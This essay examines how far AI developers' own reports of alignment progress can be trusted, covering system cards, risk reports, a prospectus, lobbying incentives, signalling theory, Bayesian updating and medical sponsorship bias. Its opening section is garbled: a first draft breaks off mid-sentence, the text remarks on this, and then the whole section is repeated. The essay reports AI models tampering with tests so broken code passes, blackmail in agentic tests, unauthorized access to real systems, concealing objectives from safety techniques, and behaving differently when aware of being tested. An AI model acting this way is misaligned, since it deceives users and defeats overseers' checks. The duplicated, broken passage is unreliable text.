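# How Far AI Developers' Own Reports of Alignment Progress Can Be Trusted

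## What developers claim, and how a claim can mislead

In artificial intelligence (AI), alignment is the degree to which a model tries to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. "Tries" describes a pattern of behavior without implying an inner life. Alignment is different from ability. A coding model that cannot fix a bug has only failed at the task, but one that tampers with the tests so that the broken program appears to pass has done something its user did not want. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to do this.

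Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, then train it further toward the behavior they want. Because they don't program that behavior line by line, they have to test the model to find out what it actually does.

Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the current limit of capability, usually taken to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. These companies hold the models, training records and usage logs, so most of what the public knows about alignment comes from them. A developer's public statement about how aligned its models are, or how well its alignment work is going, is a self-assessment. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify such statements, and they compare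 the present arrangement to companies "checking their own homework."

### Where the claims appear

Developers make claims about alignment most regularly in system cards, which they publish with a model to report their capability and safety tests. Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests in it.

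A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote an early one as practice, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Two reviews came out with it, one by Anthropic staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The format had grown considerably by August 2026, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which are the skills a model would need to misbehave unnoticed.

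Other self-assessments are less formal. Researchers publish essays, such as the one in which Leike argues that alignment improved markedly during 2025. Executives also make broad statements. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that it has made "significant progress" toward its charter, and adds that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith. Companies that sell shares also describe their risks to investors in documents such as prospectuses, where a materially false statement can bring legal liability.

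### Six kinds of claim

All these documents mix statements of quite different sorts. It helps to pull them apart.

1. A measurement is the result of a test. Leike writes that agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own acts against the people it works for (by blackmail, say), went to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.
2. A method claim describes what the developer did in training. Leike attributes that drop to training material which the team made for the purpose.
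3. An internal fact concerns how the company runs things. In the September system card, Anthropic states that Claude Opus 4.8 has replaced Claude Opus 4.6 in its main system for reviewing model activity after the event.
4. A verdict is an overall judgment. In the same card Anthropic puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low."
5. A forecast is about models or methods to come. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work to keep risks low, and that it believed it had an achievable path to doing so.
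6. A promise is a commitment about the company's own conduct. Anthropic commits, under what it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish what it finds.

One word can blur the distinction between two of these. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Most readers will take "safer" as a verdict on the model, but the company has only measured its performance on those tests.

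Verdicts deserve the most care because they are the claims people repeat. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, explains how the company reaches one. For a model to do harm by its own action, it must attempt something harmful and the attempt must succeed. Staff therefore assess the model's inclinations and the company's defenses separately, drawing on tests, training data, experience with earlier models and monitoring. They then combine the two assessments, without a formula, into a verdict, in this case that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models." The company's remark in the same document that Mythos Preview appears to be its best-aligned model so far is also a verdict, though a comparative one.

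Later events made this plain. On July 30, 2026, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts, the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. In August it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low." Yet by Anthropic's own account its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, and it moved because the incidents had left it less certain. That was a judgment call, and to my mind a defensible one would be too strong a word for nobody's

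The last sentence above came out garbled, so this is the complete section again, to replace that draft.

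## What developers claim, and how a claim can mislead

The alignment of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the degree to which it tries to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. "Tries" describes a pattern of behavior and implies nothing about an inner life. Alignment is different from ability. A coding model that cannot fix a bug lacks ability, but tampering with the tests so that the broken program appears to pass is a failure of alignment, because the user did not want that. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a habit of doing this.

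Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, then train it further toward the conduct they want. Because they don't write its behavior line by line, they have to test the model to learn how it behaves.

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train models at or near the current limit of capability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Frontier developers hold the models, training records and usage logs, so most of what the public knows about alignment comes from them. A self-assessment is a developer's public statement about how aligned its models are or how well its alignment work is going. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify such statements, and they compare the present arrangement to companies "checking their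 own homework."

### Where the claims appear

Developers make claims about alignment most regularly in system cards, which they publish with their models to report tests of capability and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests in it. OpenAI also publishes system cards.

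A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote an early one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice. They concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The report came out with two reviews, one by Anthropic staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The format had grown a good deal by the following August, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out its case on misalignment as eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the skills a model would need to misbehave without anyone noticing).

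Other self-assessments are less formal. Researchers publish essays; Leike, for example, published one arguing that alignment had improved markedly during 2025. Executives make broad statements. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, writes that the company has made "significant progress" toward its charter, and adds that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith. Companies that sell shares also describe their risks to investors in documents such as prospectuses, where a materially false statement can bring legal liability.

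### Six kinds of claim

All these documents mix statements of quite different sorts, and it helps to pull them apart.

1. A measurement is the result of a test. Leike writes that agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own acts against the people it works for (by blackmail, say), went to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.
2. A method claim describes what the developer did in training. Leike attributes that drop to training material which the team made for the purpose.
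3. An internal fact concerns how the company runs things. In the September system card, Anthropic states that Claude Opus 4.8 has replaced Claude Opus 4.6 in its main system for reviewing model activity after the event.
4. A verdict is an overall judgment. In the same card Anthropic puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low."
5. A forecast is about models or methods to come. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would have to speed up its work to keep risks low, and that it believed it had an achievable path to doing so.
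6. A promise is a commitment about the company's own conduct. Anthropic commits, under what it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish what it finds.

A single word can make two of these hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Most readers will take "safer" as a verdict on the model, but the company has only measured its performance on those tests.

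Verdicts deserve the most care, because they are the claims people repeat. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains how the company reached its verdict on a model called Claude Mythos Preview. A model can do harm by its own action only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds, so staff assess the model's inclinations and the company's defenses separately, drawing on tests, training data, monitoring and experience with earlier models. They then combine the two assessments, without a formula, into a phrase describing the risk, in this case "very low, but higher than for previous models." The same document also gives a comparative verdict, that Mythos Preview appears to be the company's best-aligned model so far.

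Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on July 30, 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had left it less certain, though it believed that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Judgment made this rating more cautious, but it could as easily make a rating less cautious, and a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell how much of it is judgment.

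### Four ways to mislead

A claim can mislead because the speaker knows it is false. This is the charge people reach for first and the hardest to establish, since a false statement is not yet a lie. From May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations. Suppose an employee had said during those months that the filters covered everything. The statement would have been false, but only someone who knew about the gap would have been lying. (Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, in its August risk report.)

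A developer can mislead through selective reporting without making a false statement. If it runs twenty tests and publishes only the twelve that improved, each published result is true, but the public gets the wrong picture. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz faced the same problem in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The August report moderately reassured Mowshowitz, who was impressed that the company had volunteered so many of its own mistakes, but only on the presumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it." Redactions are a milder problem because readers can see that something is missing. Anthropic blacks out some passages in the public versions of its risk reports, citing misuse and commercial secrets.

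A claim can also mislead through sincere bias, when the speaker believes it. Anthropic once surveyed its technical staff on how much more productive an AI model made them, and the typical answer was about four times. METR suspects that those answers were too high, according to findings that Anthropic printed in its September system card. The staff may have answered honestly, since people are poor judges of their own speed. The same bias can easily affect alignment work. The person who decides which scenarios to test and whether an odd transcript counts as a failure may have spent a year on the fix being tested. People are also more likely to look for a bug in the test when the result is disappointing than when it is welcome.

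Outsiders can be misled too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of a newer Anthropic model that hardly ever seemed to cheat. When the automatic grader flagged a few runs as cheating, peralice skimmed them and suspected that the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

The remaining possibility is that the test misses the problem. Developers now rely heavily on automated behavioral audits, in which one AI model tries to draw bad behavior from another, for example by confronting it with an imminent shutdown, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Leike calls these audits the best alignment metric available but also "very imperfect." An audit can detect bad behavior only if one of its scenarios provokes that behavior and the judge model recognizes it.

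Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change the model's behavior and make test results misleading. In one of peralice's test environments, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line told it that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one rather artificial setup, and peralice calls them tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

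Test scores can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and naming the wrong purpose moved its score in the opposite direction from naming the right one. That may help explain peralice's result, since the added line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark.

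### An honest company that is wrong

A hypothetical company wants its model to stop deleting files people need. Its engineers build 1,000 test tasks in which the model must tidy a cluttered disk where a few files are marked "keep." The old model deletes a marked file in 120 of the tasks, and the new one does so in 2. The company publishes both numbers and the full test, and announces that the model is now safe to use on customers' disks.

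The new model has learned to detect the mark. Customers don't mark their files, and within a week one of them has lost the only copy of a thesis. Nobody at the company lied or held back a result, and an outsider who reran all 1,000 tasks would have got the same result, 2.

Readers would have been right to believe the number in the announcement, but not the sentence after it. "Do you trust the company?" is therefore a poor question unless the asker specifies what the company is being trusted to get right. A reader can trust a company to report its scores accurately while doubting that the scores measure the right thing, or accept both and still think the company's conclusion is too strong.

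METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) treats the adequacy of the information separately from the rigor of the analysis, and on the information it found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. METR was more critical of a different document. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. This is a criticism of the argument, and the risk might still be very low.

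A believable number can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings from inside the model tied its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behavior. Without that estimate, it is unclear whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

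A reader can also accept some of a document's claims and reject others. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the same model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low but flatly rejected the company's judgment that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

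## The incentives behind developers' safety statements

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's self-assessment, but they can ask what the developer stood to gain by publishing it. A company that earns more when people believe its models are aligned has a reason to say they are, whether or not it's true. The statement may well be true, but it is weaker evidence than the same statement from someone with nothing at stake.

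Developers compete for customers, investors and scarce researchers, want regulation they find acceptable, and have reputations to protect. These pressures give them reasons to slant what they publish, usually toward reassurance. Sometimes the same pressures encourage candor, and occasionally they encourage exaggerating the danger.

### Competition and share sales

A bad safety result can delay a release and lose the developer customers to a rival. Staff working to a deadline therefore have reason to test less, settle close calls in favor of release, and describe remaining problems mildly, all of which they can do without lying. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, when they had previously had months. Testers with less time find fewer problems, and readers of a system card can't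 distinguish that from better alignment.

Selling shares adds to the pressure, because investors pay less for a business that may have to stop. The obvious case to study is Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026, which raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic had filed its prospectus about a month earlier, and incentives alone would suggest that it was written to be reassuring.

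*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the losses from an AI catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also highlights Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives or behavior, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." For readers of system cards, this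 warning matters more than the one about extinction because it concerns Anthropic's own alignment measurements.

A disclosure that hurts the speaker's interests deserves extra credit. The prospectus deserves some of that credit but not all, because shareholders have a weaker case against a company that warned them of a risk than against one that hid it, so its lawyers will list every risk they can think of. The State of AI, a news site, argues that this liability makes the prospectus more serious than Anthropic's earlier talk of danger, which did the company little harm and helped it stand out. The argument is fair about omissions but less persuasive about emphasis, because a list that includes nearly everything gives little hint of what management expects. Statements about the past are more useful. Mills reports that Anthropic also disclosed the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests,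 which involved four models, and lawyers would not add such incidents just to make the list complete.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, came away from the same filing with nearly the opposite impression, concluding that the company was playing down the danger, and its own willingness to pay for safety, to look like an ordinary business. Both impressions can be right, because Anthropic's warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies but mild compared with what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains instead that Anthropic wrote at great length about the risks to shareholders and said little about the risks to everyone else. But a prospectus exists to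 inform shareholders, so a reader who wants to know about danger to the public has to look in documents that carry less legal risk for the company.

### Lawmakers

A developer that wants light regulation has reason to persuade lawmakers that the risks are small or already under control. For example, Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged European officials the previous year not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" under the AI Act, a label that would have brought strict duties. Microsoft and Google had lobbied similarly. By the time the article came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for AI regulation. OpenAI's argument that the risk lies in particular uses of a system is defensible, but the company was assessing its own product for officials whose decision could cost it money.

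A more recent example concerns alignment itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an account by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. By Calvin's account, Anthropic wrote to Congress about the incidents in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems. The company blamed a mistake in setting up the tests and said this explained the incidents better than misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. The explanation might be right, but it was convenient for Anthropic, which offered it to the people most able to regulate the company. Amodei has since agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

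Some critics suspect that developers exaggerate danger to win rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Compliance costs hurt small firms more than large ones, so an established company may welcome them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. If this theory is right, readers should discount the company's warnings but not its reassurances.

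A year later the criticism came from safety advocates. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they objected to a draft federal bill, which leaked after Anthropic shared it with some congressional offices, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Calvin said the bill would override significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for federal officials to block a model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was based on ideas the company had advocated for months and left out some things it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded by this reply. The company says it will revise the draft.

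A company that exaggerates danger purely to get strict rules would not write that bill. Anthropic may instead want rules it can predict and comply with, a more ordinary motive that fits both accusations. If so, its bias would depend on the danger being discussed. It would likely emphasize the dangers its preferred rules address and speak more calmly about any danger that would justify stopping its work.

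### Hiring

Few people can build or study frontier models, and many of those who can are worried about where the technology is going. A developer can hire them more easily if it looks responsible, so it has reason to present its alignment work as important, well funded and likely to succeed. For example, in the July 2023 post announcing its Superalignment team, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years and invited researchers to apply.

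People also tend to join a developer because they find its approach convincing, and to leave when they no longer do. The staff who write the system card are therefore, on average, people who already find the evidence reassuring, which can bias their account even when they are entirely honest.

But people who join a company for its safety reputation can then see whether the company deserves it. *The State of AI* reports that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for that reason in 2026 and quit in September over safety concerns. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon stood with more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing. Employees can also push a company to change before they leave. In 2018, thousands of Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. Google decided not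 to renew the contract and published principles for its AI work. A developer that misleads the public about safety usually also has to mislead some of its staff or rely on them to stay silent.

### Reputation

Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety. On the day the company listed, its president, Daniela Amodei, told the audience at the Nasdaq that a "safety-first" culture was a large part of what set it apart. A company with that brand gains more than a rival would from a good alignment result and loses more from a bad one.

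The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI (systems that build better AI systems) while warning against it. They also accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, weakening its pledges, and lobbying for self-serving rules. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, observes that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI. They include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, as well as safety researchers.

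The charge of racing is the easiest to check because it rests on two published statements. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) compares Amodei's warning in September that self-improvement could outrun human control with the prospectus, in which Anthropic discloses that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, calls this having "two faces." As a charge of deceit, that seems too strong, because Anthropic published both statements, though building something while warning about it may still be reckless or hypocritical.

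Telling different audiences different things would be worse, and there is some evidence of that. In September, a television interviewer asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans. According to So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was to call the chance that things go wrong "not all that high." So8res is the username of Nate Soares, a longtime advocate of halting the race who also signed the statement. Amodei's own estimate was 10% to 25%, which few viewers would have guessed from the interview.

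The critics have incentives too. Some of the signatories run AI companies, and advocacy groups gain attention by attacking a famous company just before a record share sale. The Future of Life Institute quotes the statement as calling for limits on Anthropic's political influence, but the quoted words don't appear in the text on the statement's site. The error is small and may come from a draft, but a developer that misquoted a document this way would be criticized for it.

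Anthropic's answer to such criticism is what it calls the "race to the top." Amodei set it out at length in October, a month before the statement, in a reply to Calvin described in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The argument is that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by building AI responsibly and succeeding commercially, and that this works only if the company is at the frontier. A spokesperson gave Nolan much the same account for an article published ten days after the statement. The argument is a coherent reason to build what one fears, but it doesn't make the company's self-assessments more reliable and may make them less so. Rivals will copy Anthropic's methods only if the methods seem to work, so even someone who sincerely believes in the strategy has a reason to want the results to look good.

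OpenAI faces a related accusation in a Florida lawsuit, which alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe despite known risks, according to *Anthropic's IPO and AI's reckoning with scale* (2026). This is so far only an allegation, but one would expect a company selling to the general public to be biased in this way.

### Warnings as advertising, and the price of getting caught

Critics have long accused Anthropic of calling its products dangerous to imply that they are powerful, which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) calls "doom marketing." A security expert made the same complaint to Crilly (2026) in *Security expert*. OpenAI faced the same suspicion before Anthropic existed, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, citing the risk of misuse. Many researchers called the decision a publicity stunt.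 OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

A warning about what a model can do may also advertise it. For example, a statement that a model is alarmingly good at finding security flaws may well attract customers who want flaws found. An admission that a model misbehaves, or that the company can't measure its behavior well, usually isn't an advertisement, because it is hard to think of a customer who would want a model that conceals its objectives, for example. Such an admission can still be good publicity for the company's honesty, particularly if the company also announces that it has fixed the problem.

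A company caught concealing a problem is worse off than if it had admitted it early. Google is an example from outside AI. In March 2018 it discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private profile data for years, and it told neither users nor investors. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the flaw that October. Shareholders sued over what Google's parent company had left out of its filings in the meantime, and in 2024 it agreed to pay $350 million to settle. But the risk of being caught deters concealment only if somebody can find out, and an alignment test that a developer ran once, disliked and never mentioned leaves almost no trace for outsiders to find, unlike a leaky network.

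### Cheap talk, costly signals and silence

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can inform a listener whose interests are close to the speaker's, but that it conveys less as their interests diverge. In the extreme case, a developer with a dangerous model gains as much from saying "our model is aligned" as a developer with a safe one, so both say it and a listener learns nothing from the statement.

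A costly signal can be more informative, but only if it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence modeled employers who can't observe ability and look at education instead. A degree is informative in this model only because earning one is harder for less able people.

Amodei replied to Calvin by listing nine decisions from the past year that had helped safety and hurt the business, in effect costly signals. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. Its filters against biological weapons are strict enough that rivals use them as a selling point against it. It also backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, and turned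 away companies under Chinese control. Amodei conceded that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions hurt the business substantially, but suspects that other considerations forced several of them.

Even if all the costs were real and voluntary, they would show that Anthropic will give up money to prevent misuse of its models, but very little about whether Claude tries to do what people intend. Spence's condition fails because a four-month delay costs a developer about as much with a badly aligned model as with a well-aligned one. The condition holds when a developer lets outsiders test its model freely and publish whatever they find, because this costs the developer little if the model is well aligned and is ruinous if it isn't.

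Anthropic's legal form is a similarly limited signal. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this might lead some investors to value its shares lower. If there was such a discount, it didn't prevent the largest share sale in history, so the signal can't have cost the company very much.

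Customers can also learn from a developer's decision not to publish. Suppose five developers have measured their models' alignment and obtained honest scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If nobody publishes, customers assume each model has the average score, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The remaining three scores average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 also publishes. Customers can then infer that the developer who stayed silent has the lowest score. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

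In practice the chain breaks easily, because it requires customers to know that a developer has a score to publish and to assume the worst when they don't see one. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the second requirement in laboratory experiments for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Players often withheld poor results, and the players on the other side weren't suspicious enough when they did.

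AI developers sometimes release models without the usual safety documentation. Google did so with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. Either explanation could be true, and neither gap shows that the company had found something bad. Still, readers can reasonably refuse to assume that the missing results were good. Assuming so would be unfair to companies that disclose more. Anthropic supplies so many of the embarrassing examples partly because it publishes so much, and if the public punishes only disclosed failures, every developer will learn to disclose less.

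### How far a report should move a belief

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is well aligned. If it is, its developer has a 90% chance of publishing a favorable report. If it is badly aligned, that chance is still 60%, because tests miss problems and the company chooses which tests to run. These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones.

Now picture 200 such models, 100 of each sort. The well-aligned models get 90 favorable reports and the badly aligned ones get 60. Of the 150 models with favorable reports, 90 deserve them, which is 60%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the same answer:

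P(aligned | favorable report) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

So the report has raised the reader's confidence that the model is well aligned from 50% to 60%. An outside test that a well-aligned model passes with probability 0.9 and a badly aligned one with probability 0.2 would raise it more. Out of 100 models of each kind, 90 well-aligned and 20 badly aligned ones would pass, so a pass would raise the reader's confidence from 50% to about 82%.

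Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters, and it is 1.5 for the developer's report and 4.5 for the outside test. If a developer would publish good news whatever it found, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 50%. A missing report can be more informative than a favorable one. In the example, 10 well-aligned and 40 badly aligned models get no favorable report, so a reader who notices the absence should lower their estimate to 20%.

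Selective reporting alone can cause most of this damage. Suppose the developer runs the same test as the outsider, but runs it four times and publishes a pass if any run succeeds. A badly aligned model passes a single run with probability 0.2, so if the runs are independent, it passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. A well-aligned model almost certainly passes at least one. A published pass then raises the reader's confidence that the model is well aligned to only about 63%, even though the test is the same and the published result is true.

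Several reports from one developer are not independent evidence, because they share staff, methods and motives. Three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 77%. If three reports from one developer also share every blind spot, the second and third add nothing to the first.

### What research on industry funding found

Medicine has studied this problem for decades. The standard source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) by Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, a review for Cochrane, an organization that compiles medical evidence. It covers 75 papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. Manufacturers' studies reported favorable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often, so if half of the other studies reported such results, about 64% of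 the manufacturers' studies would. Manufacturers' studies also reached favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. There were too few data on harms to tell whether the two groups differed, since the ratio was 1.37 but the plausible range ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks of quality, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Yet their conclusions matched their own results less often. The same problem could arise when an AI developer draws a conclusion about a model's safety from a test score.

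A study can be soundly executed and still be biased by its design. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, in a paper whose title begins *Why olanzapine beats risperidone, risperidone beats quetiapine, and quetiapine beats olanzapine*. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-sponsored trials, and those results can't all be right. A sponsor can get a favorable result by, for instance, choosing an unsuitable dose of the rival drug.

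Selective publication can also make results look better than they are. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's files on 74 trials with the journal articles about them. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the agency had judged only 51% of all 74 positive.

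The Cochrane evidence is also limited because sponsors are not assigned to studies at random. Companies may choose to test the products most likely to work, and the papers defined "favorable" in different ways.

Much of this carries over to AI. A frontier developer chooses the test scenarios, the comparison model, the wording of the conclusion and what to publish. In some respects, its claims are harder to check than a drug company's. Drug trials can count deaths, which leave little room for interpretation, but whether a transcript shows deception is often a matter of judgment. Turner and colleagues could expose the missing trials only because a regulator held the full set, and no regulator holds a full set of alignment tests.

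Other differences favor the developers. Their engineers need accurate results to fix the model, whereas a drug company can't redesign a molecule after a disappointing trial. Outsiders can test a released model for far less than a clinical trial costs. Anthropic has also, to some extent, built its brand on disclosing its models' flaws, which drug companies don't do with side effects. The figure of 1.27 therefore can't be used to estimate the bias in AI, which could be larger or smaller.

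The worked example shows how much a modest-looking bias can matter. The developer's reports are favorable for 75% of all models, and the outside test is favorable for 55%. The ratio of 1.36 is close to what the Cochrane team found for conclusions, and a gap of that size cut the reader's update from 32 percentage points to 10.

The bias can also be far larger where the writer has more discretion. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Writing a risk report, like writing a review article, involves weighing evidence and reaching a judgment, so a risk report's conclusion deserves more suspicion than its test scores.

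Incentives are a reason to look for bias in a particular document, but they do not prove that it is biased. Even if sponsorship caused the entire effect on results in the Cochrane review, roughly four in five of the favorable sponsored results would have been favorable under any other sponsor.

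## What close reading of the published reports finds

A patient reader with no special access can look for bias in a developer's report by comparing its conclusion with the evidence in the same report.

### Strong results without a stated threshold

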